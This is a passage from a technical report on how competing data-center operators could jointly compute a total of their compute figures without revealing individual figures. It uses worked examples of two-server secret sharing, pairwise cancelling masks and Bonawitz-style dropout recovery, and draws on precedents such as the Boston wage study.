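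Every operator also has to take part twice, first to exchange shares and then to publish a partial sum. Lapets and colleagues wanted Boston employers to be able to submit their wage data once, from a web browser, and then leave, so their software split the data between two outside parties instead of among the employers. Data-center operators can keep a server running for a few days to complete both steps more easily than those employers could.

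Lapets and colleagues also found that the simplicity of additive sharing was critical in explaining the wage study to participants without technical training. An operator's lawyers can check the additive example above with a pocket calculator. With Shamir's method, they would have to accept polynomials and division modulo a prime, and also that a few competitors acting together could read their company's figure.

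## Sending shares to two or more independent servers

Operators that exchange shares directly must each run software that communicates with every competitor's and stay available until the partial sums are out. They can avoid both by sending their shares to outside servers that do the adding. Pullonen-Raudvere, Kisand and colleagues (2024) point out in *JOCONDE D2.1 Technology Survey and Analysis* that real deployments of secure computation often have to separate the parties supplying the data from those doing the computing. Much research assumes that the same parties do both.

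### Two servers add for five operators

Suppose two independent bodies run one server each.

1. Operator i draws a random number from 0 to R − 1 and sends it, encrypted, to server 1.
2. It subtracts this number from its figure, modulo R, and sends the result, encrypted, to server 2.
3. Each server adds up the numbers it has received and passes only the sum to the regulator.
4. The regulator adds the two sums modulo R.

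| Operator | Figure | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200 | 71,946 | 31,257 |
| B | 2,100 | 15,308 | 86,795 |
| C | 1,400 | 88,421 | 12,982 |
| D | 900 | 42,767 | 58,136 |
| E | 400 | 60,539 | 39,864 |
| Sum, modulo 100,003 | 8,000 | 78,975 | 29,028 |

The two sums add up to 108,003, which wraps to 8,000. With more servers, each operator splits its figure into more shares in the same way. The number of messages grows in proportion to the number of operators. Ten operators send 20 messages to two servers, compared with the 90 they would exchange among themselves.

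If E never reports, its row is missing from the table and the other rows stay the same. The servers' sums become 18,436 and 89,167, which give 7,600, the correct total for the other four. In direct sharing, an operator that dropped out after the exchange took shares of everyone else's figures with it. Here operators hold no shares of each other's figures, so there is nothing to repair. An operator can also go offline after sending its two shares, and its figure still counts.

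If E's connection fails after its share has reached server 1 but not server 2, the sums give the wrong total, 68,139. The servers can prevent this by comparing lists of senders before they add. Server 1 then leaves out E's share, and the other operators don't have to do anything.

Both servers have to finish, because if either loses its data, the other's sum is useless and all five operators must report again. Shamir's method would help here too. With three servers and a threshold of 2, any two could produce the total, but they could also reconstruct every operator's figure.

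### What the operators have to trust

The two servers in the example can together find A's figure by adding 71,946 and 31,257. In direct additive sharing, A kept one of its own shares, so nobody could reconstruct its figure without A's help. With outside servers, A keeps no share, so its privacy depends on at least one server not pooling its data with the others.

Collusion among operators matters less. Even if C, D and E cooperate with server 1 and know the total, they can't work out how A and B's combined 5,300 units divide between them without A's or B's share from server 2. So the operators only need to worry about the servers colluding, not about which competitors might. If the servers did pool their data, nobody else would notice, as with colluding operators.

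A server could also falsify the total. If server 2 reported 29,528 instead of 29,028, the regulator would get 8,500 and have no way to tell. The scheme therefore assumes that the servers are honest but curious and don't collude.

### The Boston wage study

The closest precedent is the Boston wage study mentioned earlier. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a body created by the city's mayor, wanted to measure gender and racial pay gaps from employers' own payroll data. Employers supported the idea but feared legal and commercial trouble if they handed over the data. According to Himmelsbach and colleagues, the third parties that the organizers asked to hold the data also feared lawsuits. Boston University then offered to run a server that would never have access to the data.

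The university acts as the service provider, and the Council acts as the analyst, which learns the totals. Lapets and colleagues describe the protocol as follows.

1. The analyst creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the analyst can decrypt, with the private key.
2. Each employer draws a random mask, adds it to its figure modulo 2^64, and sends the masked figure to the service provider.
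3. The employer encrypts the mask with the analyst's public key and sends that to the service provider as well.
4. After the session closes, the service provider adds up the masked figures. The analyst downloads this one sum and all the encrypted masks, decrypts the masks, adds them up and subtracts the result.

This is two-server sharing with subtraction at the end. If the five operators used it, A could draw the mask 68,746 and send 71,946, the number server 1 received in the table. With matching masks for the others, the masks would add up to 70,975, and the analyst would subtract that from the sum of the masked reports: 78,975 − 70,975 = 8,000. The service provider never learns the total, because it can't read the masks.

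Passing everything through the service provider is convenient because employers need only one connection and the analyst has to be online only at the start and the end. The ring would have been much harder to run, because every employer would have had to keep the software going for days or weeks, and one correction would have restarted the whole sum.

The drawback is that one database holds both the masked figures and the encrypted masks. Anyone who copied it and later broke the analyst's key could read every employer's submission. Lapets and colleagues argue that the server doesn't need to be secure because an outsider who copies everything on it learns nothing, but that is true only until someone breaks the encryption. The 2016 software used 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are too short for figures that must stay secret for years. A system for compute reports should use stronger encryption or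 send the masks directly to the analyst.

The security claim covers an honest-but-curious attacker who controls at most one party. If the university and the Council pooled their data, they could read everything. Lapets and colleagues rely on incentives to prevent this, because both bodies wanted the study to succeed and holding raw payroll data would have exposed them to legal liability. They mention that the service provider could make later collusion harder by keeping only a running total and discarding each masked figure on arrival. But then it would have no old entry to replace when an employer sent a correction.

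An employer could correct its data by resubmitting as often as it liked until the session closed, and each submission overwrote the last. Sessions were designed to last about two weeks. The service provider would not let the analyst compute a total from fewer than five contributors.

About 40 employers took part in 2015, about 70 in 2016, and 114 in 2017. The 2017 participants had 166,705 employees, which Lapets and colleagues put at roughly 16 percent of the Greater Boston workforce. The protocol works outside the laboratory, and with many more contributors than there are large data-center operators.

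The growth is weaker evidence that employers trusted the cryptography. Lapets and colleagues report that some employers still insisted that the university and the Council sign non-disclosure agreements, although the data they submitted "contained no meaningful information content". The demand had some basis, because the two bodies could read the data if they combined what they held, though neither could read it alone. Lapets and colleagues suggest that a "non-collusion agreement", with civil penalties that a court could enforce, would suit this purpose better.

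The project took two years from conception to first use. Himmelsbach and colleagues attribute this to the time spent explaining the method to wary companies and making the software easy to use without technical training. Running costs have been low since then. Data-center operators have plenty of engineers, so they would need less help with the software, but persuading their lawyers might take just as long.

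### From a voluntary study to a state law

Taking part in the Boston study was voluntary, but a regulator would probably want to make compute reports compulsory. A Massachusetts law signed in 2024 makes wage reports compulsory for employers with 100 or more workers, and the state publishes totals. In 2025 the state chose Boston University to build the platform for those totals.

Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* describes a system in which employers send their masked pay totals to the university's server and their masks to an independent third party. The third party adds up the masks and returns only the sum, which the university subtracts from the sum of the masked totals. The university learns the total without holding any individual mask, whereas in the Boston study the body that wanted the total held every employer's mask.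 The state departments that publish the results run neither server.

A similar arrangement would suit operators who don't want the regulator to hold even half of their data. The regulator would then need help from two other bodies, instead of one, to read a figure.

Massachusetts is only a partial precedent. The state's first report, in May 2025, covered the makeup of the workforce, and the wage reports were still in preparation. The law also requires employers to file their wage reports with the office of the Secretary of the Commonwealth, and Boston University doesn't explain how those filings relate to the masked totals. If a government office receives the unmasked reports, the masks hide employers' data from the university and the public but not from the state.

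### Rejecting impossible figures without reading them

Neither server alone could detect that an operator had entered an impossible figure such as 99,003, because a share of it looks as random as any other. The two servers can rule out such figures together, using a method from *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, a planned internet standard by Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026).

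In the protocol, each client splits its measurement into two shares and encrypts one for a server called the Leader and the other for a server called the Helper. The client sends both to the Leader, which forwards the Helper's share but cannot read or alter it. Each server adds up its own shares, and a party called the Collector combines the two sums. Neither server sees a measurement as long as at least one of them is honest. The Collector may also run one of the servers, much as the Council did in Boston.

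Before adding a report, the servers can check a zero-knowledge proof attached by the client. Bonawitz and colleagues considered such proofs too demanding for phones in 2017, but they are a normal part of this method. For the five operators, a proof could show that a figure is between 0 and 20,000, so the servers would reject 99,003. They would still accept a false figure within that range, such as A reporting 2,200 instead of 3,200.

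The protocol is not yet a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, was still working on draft 20, dated 21 October 2026. The working group had reached consensus, but the formal write-up was still due and the text needed another revision. The group had originally planned to submit the protocol for approval in December 2023. Operators could build on the draft now, but they might have to adapt their software later.

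The bigger problem is that the protocol is designed for "a large set of clients", such as people using the same software, and its designers consider large numbers necessary for reasonable privacy. Five operators could do the arithmetic and follow the draft's rules against late and repeated reports, but they would not get the privacy that large numbers provide. The draft also requires exactly two servers, so a group that wants three would need another protocol.

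### Letting some participants do the adding

If no outside body seems trustworthy enough, a few participants can do the servers' job. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) presents such a protocol for federated learning, in which many devices train an AI model together without sending their raw data to a central server. The central server picks a small committee of devices at random. The other devices split their updates into threshold shares and send one to each committee member. The members return only partial sums, from which the server can reconstruct the total even if some members drop out.

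Mehmood and colleagues found their protocol 4.6 times as fast as the best earlier one when 100,000 devices each contributed 100,000 numbers. In the largest case they modelled, a committee of 1,607 would serve a million devices.

Ten operators are too few to choose a safe committee at random. Mehmood and colleagues choose the committee's size so that the probability of too many colluders on it is below 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. Suppose three of the ten operators collude, and a random committee of three receives additive shares. The colluders have a 1 in 120 chance of filling all three seats. If the operators draw a new committee every quarter, this happens about once in 30 years on average, and the colluders can then read the other seven operators' figures.

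The protocol also leaves out the committee's own data, because devices on the committee only add up other devices' updates. This hardly matters when there are thousands of other devices. But if A and B formed the committee for the five operators, the total would be 2,700 instead of 8,000. A and B could fix this by sharing their own figures too, though a group this small would do better to put every operator on the committee, which is the direct sharing described earlier.

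### A shared service for public bodies

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has worked out in detail how public bodies could run such servers. Its JOCONDE project, carried out with the Estonian company Cybernetica from April 2024 to March 2026, designed a service that would let statistical offices and their partners compute joint results without showing one another their data. According to Cybernetica, the project delivered specifications, a legal analysis and a small prototype, but left the working system to future projects.

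Cybernetica's *JOCONDE D1.1 Usage Scenarios and System Requirements* (2025) separates three roles: input parties supply data, computing parties run the servers, and output parties receive results. It calls for at least three computing parties that are independent of one another. Eurostat would manage membership and appoint three default computing parties, but must not become a single point of trust. An auditor independent of the computing parties would check everyone, including Eurostat.

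*JOCONDE D4.1 System Specification and Architecture* (Tali, Kisand and colleagues, 2025) requires the system to stay secure even if two of the three computing parties collude or an intruder takes both over. The servers would also run inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that shield data from the machine's owner, so an attacker would have to defeat the hardware as well as the secret sharing.

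Before a computation starts, all input and output parties must approve a written specification. It lists who supplies what, the exact calculation, who gets the result, and the deadlines. The servers run only that calculation and must delete the input data afterwards. For compute reports, the specification could fix the counting rule, the cap, and the recipients of the total. The regulator couldn't get the sum of A and B alone from the servers unless every operator had agreed to it.

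An input party may also run one of the servers itself. *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics* (Talviste, 2025) presents this as part of the strongest control a participant can have over its data, because the participant can stop the computation. For a sum with additive shares, A would in effect be keeping one of its own shares again, but it could also block the total for everyone else. If all five operators ran servers, they would again be sending shares directly to one another.

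JOCONDE's rules seem a good model for compute reports, but its technical system seems more elaborate than they require. Its designers had to support many kinds of analysis on detailed confidential records, whereas compute reports need only one sum each quarter. Cybernetica itself cautions that the system may need changes to fit other fields. The approval procedure and independent auditor would be useful for compute reports even if the servers ran only a spreadsheet.

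### Who could run the servers for compute reports

The simplest pair is the regulator and a contractor it pays, but this gives operators little protection from the regulator. If the US government can compel companies to disclose their compute figures, as Lu thinks likely, it might also be able to compel the contractor to hand over its shares. The arrangement would still help against leaks, since a hacker or a dishonest employee would get only half of the shares from either server.

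The servers would be safer if two bodies with opposing interests ran them. The regulator could run one, and an audit firm that the operators hire jointly could run the other. The firm would lose its clients if it gave the regulator their figures, and the regulator has no reason to help the firm learn them. However, the operators' firm might be tempted to lower the total, and nobody could detect this from the sums alone.

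A university or a national statistics office could run a third server. The group would then choose between additive shares and threshold shares with a threshold of 2. Additive shares stay private unless all three bodies collude. Threshold shares can expose a falsified sum, but they let any two bodies reconstruct every figure. Additive shares look better if the main concern is privacy, because five operators can resend a few numbers within a day if a server fails, but they can't take back a leaked figure. If the regulator doubts the operators' firm, it may prefer threshold shares.

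Compute reports raise a hosting problem that wage data did not. The regulator and the audit firm may both rent their servers from cloud companies that also submit reports. If both servers ran in A's data centers, A's staff might read both sets of shares and recover every rival's figure. At least one server should therefore run on hardware that its own organization controls, outside any reporting operator's data center.

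The location of the servers also matters legally. The Boston team considered a ready-made survey service with three servers run by European organizations. Lapets and colleagues explain that one objection was that American employers might not know their legal remedies if those organizations colluded. Keeping all the servers in one country makes a non-collusion agreement easier to enforce but lets a single government demand all the shares.

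For an agreement between rival states, each government could run one server. Neither could order the other to hand over its shares, and neither would have much reason to offer them, since combining the shares would also expose its own companies' figures. But either government could withhold its sum, which would prevent the other from computing the total, or alter its sum without the other being able to prove the change.

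## Pairwise masks that cancel in the sum

With pairwise masks, each operator agrees on a random number with each of the other operators, uses these numbers to hide its figure, and sends one report to a single aggregator, which can be the regulator. Unlike secret sharing, this doesn't require operators to give pieces of their figures to competitors or outside servers.

### The dining cryptographers

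The idea comes from a puzzle in *The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988). Three cryptographers at dinner learn that someone has arranged to pay the bill anonymously. They want to know whether the payer is one of them or the US National Security Agency, without exposing a colleague who is paying. Each pair flips a coin that only those two can see, so each cryptographer sees two coins and announces whether they match. A cryptographer who is paying announces the opposite. If the number of "different" announcements is odd, a cryptographer is paying.

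This works because the coins cancel when heads count as 1, tails count as 0, and all addition is modulo 2. Each announcement is the sum of two coins, plus 1 if the announcer paid. Every coin appears in two announcements, so it contributes 0 or 2 to the total, and 2 wraps to 0. Only the payer's 1 remains. The two non-payers can't tell who added it, because neither can see the coin between their two companions.

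Chaum wanted to send anonymous messages, one bit per round, and networks that do this are now called DC-nets. Adding up compute figures takes a larger modulus. Chaum mentioned that generalization in passing but wrote that it "seems to offer little practical advantage". More than twenty years later, Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss, in *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid*, and Ács and Castelluccia, in *DREAM* (2012), used masks with a larger modulus to total households' electricity readings without showing the supplier any single one. Bonawitz and colleagues describe their 2017 protocol for phones as quite similar to Ács and Castelluccia's.

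### Ten masks for five operators

Put the operators in a fixed order, such as alphabetical. Every pair u and v, with u first, agrees on a random number s_uv from 0 to R − 1. Operator u adds this mask to its figure and operator v subtracts it. In the formula of Bonawitz and colleagues, operator u reports

y_u = x_u + (the sum of s_uv over every v after u) − (the sum of s_vu over every v before u) modulo R.

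Each mask s_uv appears in exactly two reports, with a plus sign in y_u and a minus sign in y_v. Adding all the reports therefore cancels every mask and leaves the sum of the figures.

Five operators form 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs. Each row below shows what one operator adds to or subtracts from its figure, with R = 100,003 as before.

| Operator | Figure | Mask with A | Mask with B | Mask with C | Mask with D | Mask with E | Report |
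|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200 | | +41,877 | +90,214 | +7,635 | +83,309 | 26,229 |
| B | 2,100 | −41,877 | | +26,491 | +73,958 | +12,046 | 72,718 |
| C | 1,400 | −90,214 | −26,491 | | +64,729 | +35,180 | 84,607 |
| D | 900 | −7,635 | −73,958 | −64,729 | | +88,563 | 43,144 |
| E | 400 | −83,309 | −12,046 | −35,180 | −88,563 | | 81,311 |

A's row, for example, adds up to 226,235, which wraps to 26,229. The five reports add up to 308,009, which wraps to 8,000.

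The signs are easy to get wrong. If B added its mask with A instead of subtracting it, the total would be 91,754, and no one could tell from the reports that B had made the mistake. The operators could catch such errors in a rehearsal where everyone enters 0 and uses masks separate from the real ones. If the rehearsal reports don't add up to 0, the operators can safely show one another all the rehearsal masks to find the mistake.

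### What the aggregator learns

Bonawitz and colleagues state in a lemma that if the masks are truly random, the masked reports look like random numbers constrained only to add up to the correct total. The aggregator therefore learns nothing about the figures except their total.

Suppose A's figure were 2,100 and B's were 3,200, the reverse of the truth. If their shared mask were 42,977 instead of 41,877, they would send exactly the same two reports. Any five figures that add up to 8,000 could likewise have produced the five reports, each combination with exactly R^6 different sets of the ten masks. All sets of masks were equally likely, so the reports give the aggregator no evidence for one combination over another. Chaum proved the version of this result for arithmetic modulo 2.

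Each operator's masks add up to an additive share of zero. With their signs, A's four masks add up to 23,029 modulo R, B's to 70,618, C's to 83,207, D's to 42,244 and E's to 80,911. These five numbers look random, but they add up to 300,009, which is 0 modulo R. Each operator adds its share of zero to its figure, which turns the five reports into additive shares of the total. The partial sums in direct additive sharing are also random numbers that add up to the total, so an aggregator that sees only those sums learns exactly as much as one that sees only the masked reports.

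The two methods differ in what the operators send one another. With masks, the operators can prepare their shares of zero before anyone has measured any compute, and no operator receives a number calculated from a competitor's figure.

Pairwise masks protect against collusion just as well as direct additive sharing does. If C, D and E give the aggregator all the masks they know, it can remove those masks from the reports, leaving 45,077 for A and 60,226 for B. The mask that A and B share still hides their true figures, so the colluders again learn only that the two figures add up to 5,300 units.

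Anyone who collects all five masked reports can add them to get the total. If only the regulator should learn the total, the operators have to encrypt the reports they send it. *DREAM* does this with an extra mask that only the meter and the aggregator know. If the total is public, the aggregator could publish the masked reports too. Every operator could then check that its own report is included and that the addition is correct, which the two-server scheme didn't allow.

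*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) describes another way to check the aggregator's sum, but using it for compute reports would be a mistake. A notary collects five tags from each participant, each a weighted sum of the participant's unmasked numbers with publicly known weights. Five tags reveal little about the 60,034 numbers that each participant submits in the paper. An operator with four categories would submit only four numbers, so the notary would have five equations in four unknowns and could solve them for the operator's figures.

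### Agreeing on a seed through the aggregator

Chaum's first suggestion for distributing masks was that one partner in each pair toss many coins in advance and give the other the results on an optical disk. For compute reports, paper might be enough. Each pair would need four 4-byte masks per quarter, or 64 bytes a year, so two operators could print enough for decades on a few pages. No amount of computing power would break such masks. But ten operators would need 45 handovers, and each operator would have to store nine lists safely for years.

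The usual alternative is Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if someone else reads all their messages. It starts from a public prime p and a public base g.

1. A chooses a secret number a and sends g^a modulo p to the aggregator, which forwards it to B.
2. B chooses a secret number b and sends g^b modulo p to A in the same way.
3. A raises B's number to the power a, and B raises A's number to the power b. Both get g^(ab) modulo p.

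With p = 101 and g = 2, suppose A's secret is 37 and B's is 58. A sends 55 and B sends 47. A then computes 47^37 and B computes 55^58, and both get 82 modulo 101, which is their shared number. The aggregator has seen only 55 and 47, but with numbers this small, it could find the secrets by trying every exponent. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, or a similar calculation on an elliptic curve with much shorter keys, as Bonawitz and colleagues did. No known method breaks either on an ordinary computer.

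Each operator needs only one secret number and one public number, its public key. A combines its secret with the public keys of B, C, D and E and gets a different result with each. Ten operators can therefore obtain 45 shared secrets from ten public keys. Each pair then runs its shared secret through a hash function, which scrambles it into a seed.

A fixed algorithm turns the seed into as many masks as the pair needs. In one of Kursawe and colleagues' protocols, both meters hash their shared secret together with the number of the measurement round. A and B could hash their shared secret with a label such as "2027, first quarter, training". They would get the same mask without sending each other anything, and a different label would give an unrelated mask.

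Kursawe and colleagues use a modulus of 2^32, which suits computers because the mask is just 32 bits of the hash. With R = 100,003, the software could draw 17-bit numbers and discard any above 100,002, so that every mask is equally likely.

Generated masks are less secure than the lemma suggests. An aggregator with unlimited computing power could work out the seeds from the public keys and then read every report. If the seeds come from Diffie-Hellman, a large quantum computer could do the same, even years later, if someone had kept the public keys and the masked reports. Operators whose figures must stay secret for years should use a quantum-resistant key exchange or printed masks.

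They also have to decide how long to keep a seed. *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) sets up keys once and derives new masks from them in every round. Together with other changes, this cut the time to train a small neural network from roughly 3.5 hours to 40 minutes. A group that reports four times a year gains almost nothing from reusing keys, and Kursawe and colleagues note that long-lived keys make it difficult to protect old reports if a key leaks. If A creates a new key every quarter and deletes the old one, a later break-in at A exposes no earlier figures. Renewing the keys each quarter therefore seems better for a small group.

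### One mask, one number

Suppose the five operators use the same ten masks again next quarter. A's figure has risen to 4,100, E's has fallen to 250, and the others haven't changed. A's report goes from 26,229 to 27,129 and E's from 81,311 to 81,161. The aggregator can see a rise of 900 units at A, a fall of 150 at E and no change at the other three. It still doesn't know the figures themselves, but the changes may be more valuable to a competitor.

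The aggregator could then work out all of an operator's other figures from a single known one. Suppose everyone knew that E's data centers had been shut for a whole quarter. E's true figure for that quarter would be zero, so its report would be 80,911, the total of its masks. The aggregator could subtract 80,911 from each of E's other reports to get the true figures.

Reusing masks across categories is just as harmful. If A added the same masks to its figures of 1,900 units for training, 1,100 for inference and 200 for everything else, the first two masked reports would exceed the third by 1,700 and 900. An aggregator that guessed the third category was close to zero could then estimate the other two fairly well.

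*Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) warns about such differences in a critique of a protocol with constant masks, and recommends combining the constant key with something that changes, such as the round number. The label in the hash serves this purpose, provided no two numbers get the same label.

Operators can reuse the same masks every round if they send something other than the masked number. In another protocol by Kursawe and colleagues, each meter sends g raised to the power of its masked reading, and g changes every round. Nobody can then compare one round with the next, under the same kind of assumption that protects Diffie-Hellman. The aggregator multiplies the messages to get g raised to the power of the total, then finds the total by trying candidates, which is easy if the total is at most 100,000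 units.

This version also lets participants prove that they computed their messages correctly from a figure they had committed to, which isn't practical with hashed masks, so it may suit a regulator that requires such proofs. Otherwise, using a new label each quarter is much simpler.

### Keys the aggregator can't replace

The aggregator forwards the public keys, so it could cheat by creating four key pairs of its own and sending A the public halves, labelled B, C, D and E. A would build its masks from these keys, and the aggregator could calculate all four masks. With the masks in the table, it would subtract 23,029 from A's report of 26,229 to get A's true figure, 3,200.

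It could do this to all five operators at once, read every figure and still announce the correct total of 8,000, so nobody would notice.

To prevent this, the operators need to verify that each key belongs to the company named on it. Bonawitz and colleagues assume a public-key infrastructure, a register in which participants can enter keys only for themselves. Without one, they have to assume that the server forwards the keys honestly, since phones can't identify one another. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) uses digital signatures to show who sent each message. In Rajabi and Toorani's stricter variants, the server commits to a single list of keys after an honest registration phase, so it can't later show participants different lists.

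Data-center operators can authenticate one another more easily than phones can because they are few and already know one another. They could print their signature-verification keys in the agreement that sets up the reporting, or read them out at a meeting, and then sign each quarter's new public keys and reports. The aggregator could still delay or drop a message but couldn't forge one. An honest-but-curious aggregator wouldn't swap keys, but signing takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway.

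Verified keys don't show that the other operators are independent. Kursawe and colleagues suggest that meters keep a tamper-evident log of who is in their group, so that participants can detect a group filled with colluders. A regulator would find it hard to invent a data-center company, but it might list two subsidiaries of the same company as separate operators. Each operator should check the member list as well as the members' keys.

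### What it costs when everyone reports

The published measurements come from workloads much heavier than summing compute reports. The times below cover computation but not network delays, and none of the tests included deliberate dropouts, which would leave uncancelled masks in the sum.

| Test | Participants | Numbers from each | Time per participant | Aggregator's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 0.85 s | 2.0 s |
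| Bonawitz and colleagues | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.7 s | 4.9 s |
| Rajabi and Toorani | 10 | 60,034 | 0.02 s | 0.05 s |
| Rajabi and Toorani | 70 | 60,034 | 0.25 s | 8.0 s |
| Kursawe and colleagues | 100 | 1 | under 0.001 s | not given |

Bonawitz and colleagues found that almost all the computing time went into expanding seeds into masks. A thousand participants form 499,500 pairs, and each participant generates about 100 million random numbers. The test with 1,000 participants finished in 28 seconds over a real network between distant data centers. Ten operators with four numbers each form 45 pairs, and each operator generates 36 random numbers.

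Rajabi and Toorani's study is the closest in group size. They simulated hospitals jointly training a model to tell normal from abnormal brain recordings. In the ten-hospital runs, eight trained the model and two tested it. The times in the table are for the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, which Rajabi and Toorani ran for comparison with their own variants. Over 100 rounds of training, the protocol took 1.85 seconds per hospital and 5.35 seconds on the server, roughly a thousandth of the total running time. All the simulated hospitals ran on one computer, so these times are weak evidence of how long real institutions would take to coordinate.

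The smart-meter test is the closest to the operators' reports in the amount of data. Each meter took 1.4 seconds to derive the secrets it shared with the others, using deliberately simple and slow code. It had to do this only once, and generating the masks for a reading then took less than a millisecond. A manufacturer also ran the protocol on real electricity meters, which took less than a second per reading.

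Traffic is negligible too. In a group of ten, each operator sends one 32-byte public key, receives nine and sends a 9-byte report, for a total of 329 bytes before signatures. Direct additive sharing needs about 490 bytes, counted the same way. More usefully, the ten operators send ten reports instead of exchanging 90 shares, and each can go offline after sending its report, as long as all the others send theirs.

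Mehmood and colleagues call the need for a mask between every pair the major drawback of this protocol. Later versions for large groups let each participant share masks with only a few others, but a small group should not copy this. If the five operators were arranged in a circle and shared masks only with their neighbors, B and D could expose C's figure by giving the aggregator both of C's masks. The ring has the same weakness, and Chaum had already noted this problem with circular arrangements. With all ten masks in place, exposing C's figure would take all four other operators.

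## Recovering the total when an operator drops out

Pairwise masks cancel only if both partners' reports arrive. Suppose E agrees on masks with A, B, C and D, but its servers fail before it can report. The other four operators' reports already include their masks with E. These reports add up to 226,698, which is 26,692 modulo 100,003, while the four operators' actual figures total 7,600. The extra 19,092 is the sum of E's four masks (83,309, 12,046, 35,180 and 88,563) modulo 100,003. Since those masks are random, the aggregator can infer nothing about the total from 26,692.

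An operator that drops out before exchanging keys causes no problem, because the others never make masks with it. Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol for phones, which often lose power or signal partway through a run. They explain it as a series of repairs, each fixing a flaw in the one before.

### Asking the survivors for their masks

The aggregator can announce that E is missing and ask the other four operators for the masks they share with E. A sends 83,309, B sends 12,046, C sends 35,180 and D sends 88,563. The aggregator subtracts these from 26,692 and gets 7,600. The four operators' own figures stay hidden because each report still contains masks shared with the other three.

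But D may fail before it answers. Without D's answer, 88,563, the aggregator can't finish any sum that includes D's report, so it has to drop D as well and ask A, B and C for the masks they share with D. It can then recover 6,700, the total for those three. If C fails during this second request, the aggregator needs a third. Bonawitz and colleagues note that there could be as many rounds as participants.

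The smart-meter protocol of Ács and Castelluccia has a recovery step like this, in which each surviving meter sends one combined number instead of separate masks. Bonawitz and colleagues call it brittle because the protocol can't continue if another meter fails during the step, and repeating the step could expose the readings.

### Depositing keys in advance

The operators can avoid this chain of requests by preparing for dropouts before anyone reports. Each operator uses Shamir's method to split its private key, the secret number it uses to compute all its masks, into threshold shares. It keeps one share and gives one to each of the others. With a threshold of 4, any four of the five shares are enough to rebuild the key. These shares need a much larger prime modulus than 100,003, because a real key is about 256 bits long.

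In the toy key exchange with p = 101, A's public key was 55 and B's was 47. Suppose E's private key is 71, which makes its public key 12. When E drops out, the others send the aggregator their shares of this private key, and the aggregator rebuilds 71. It raises 55 and 47 to the power 71, modulo 101, and gets 40 and 49, the secrets E has in common with A and B. It can then hash these into seeds and generate E's masks itself.

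Any t of the surviving operators can now complete the recovery. If one of ten operators drops out and the threshold is 7, two more can drop out during the recovery without stopping it. If one of five drops out and the threshold is 4, all four survivors have to respond.

The new danger is that E was only slow. Suppose the aggregator has already rebuilt E's key and removed its masks when E's report of 81,311 arrives an hour late. E had subtracted its four masks from its figure, so the aggregator can add them back:

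81,311 + 83,309 + 12,046 + 35,180 + 88,563 = 300,409,

which wraps to 400, E's true figure. This can happen even if everyone follows the protocol. A dishonest aggregator wouldn't have to wait for an accident, since it could receive E's report on time, declare E missing and collect the shares of its key.

### A second mask for each operator

Bonawitz and colleagues close this gap with a self-mask, a second random number that each operator adds to its own report and keeps from its partners. Operators deposit threshold shares of both their self-masks and their keys. The survivors release their shares of the self-mask for each operator whose report counts and their shares of the key for each missing operator, but never both for the same operator.

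| Operator | Report with pairwise masks only | Self-mask | Report with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26,229 | 52,318 | 78,547 |
| B | 72,718 | 9,476 | 82,194 |
| C | 84,607 | 71,905 | 56,509 |
| D | 43,144 | 38,264 | 81,408 |
| E | 81,311 | 60,117 | 41,425 |

If E's report of 41,425 now arrives late, the aggregator can add back the four pairwise masks, but it gets 60,517 instead of E's figure of 400 because E's self-mask is still in place. No honest operator will release a share of that self-mask.

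### The five rounds of the full protocol

The complete protocol has five rounds.

1. Advertise keys. Each operator creates two new key pairs, one for making masks and one for encrypting shares. It signs both public keys and sends them to the aggregator, which passes the full list to everyone.
2. Share keys. Each operator checks the signatures and draws a random seed for its self-mask. It splits this seed and its private masking key into threshold shares, encrypts one share of each for every other operator, and sends them through the aggregator.
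3. Send masked figures. Each operator adds its self-mask and its pairwise masks to its figure and sends the result. It makes masks only with operators that completed round 2.
4. Confirm the survivor list. The aggregator lists the operators whose reports have arrived and sends them the list. Each one signs it, and the aggregator passes the signatures round.
5. Unmask. Each operator checks that at least t operators have signed the same list, then releases its shares under the either-or rule.

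If fewer than t reports arrive, the run ends and the aggregator learns nothing about the figures.

Suppose E completes round 2 and then disappears, with t = 4. In round 5, A, B, C and D each release five shares: one of E's key and one of each survivor's self-mask, including their own. Take A's self-mask. For simplicity, suppose A shared the mask itself modulo 100,003 instead of a seed, and that A, B, C and D hold 3,316, 2,178, 19,309 and 25,114. The interpolation weights for operators 1 to 4 are 4, −6, 4 and −1, so the aggregator calculates

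4 × 3,316 − 6 × 2,178 + 4 × 19,309 − 25,114 = 52,318.

It recovers the other three self-masks in the same way and E's pairwise masks from E's key. The rest is subtraction:

| Step | Result modulo 100,003 |
|---|---|
| Sum of the four reports | 98,652 |
| Minus the four self-masks (71,960) | 26,692 |
| Minus the masks shared with E (19,092) | 7,600 |

If E had instead dropped out after sending its report, the others would have released shares of its self-mask. The total, including E's figure, would have been 8,000.

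If each operator again has a 95 percent chance of finishing, a threshold of 4 produces a total 98 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for plain pairwise masks.

The separate encryption keys matter because the aggregator may rebuild E's masking key. If the same key protected the shares, the aggregator could also read every share that E had sent or received.

Dropout recovery also requires operators to renew their masking keys every quarter. Suppose E used the same key in two quarters, reporting normally in the first and dropping out in the second. The aggregator would learn E's self-mask in the first quarter and its key in the second, and could then remove every mask from E's first-quarter report.

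### What the deposits cost in privacy

Once operators hold shares of one another's secrets, any group that reaches the threshold t can rebuild A's key and self-mask, which together reveal A's report. With five operators and a threshold of 4, all four of A's competitors would still have to collude. With ten operators and a threshold of 7, seven competitors would be enough, instead of all nine.

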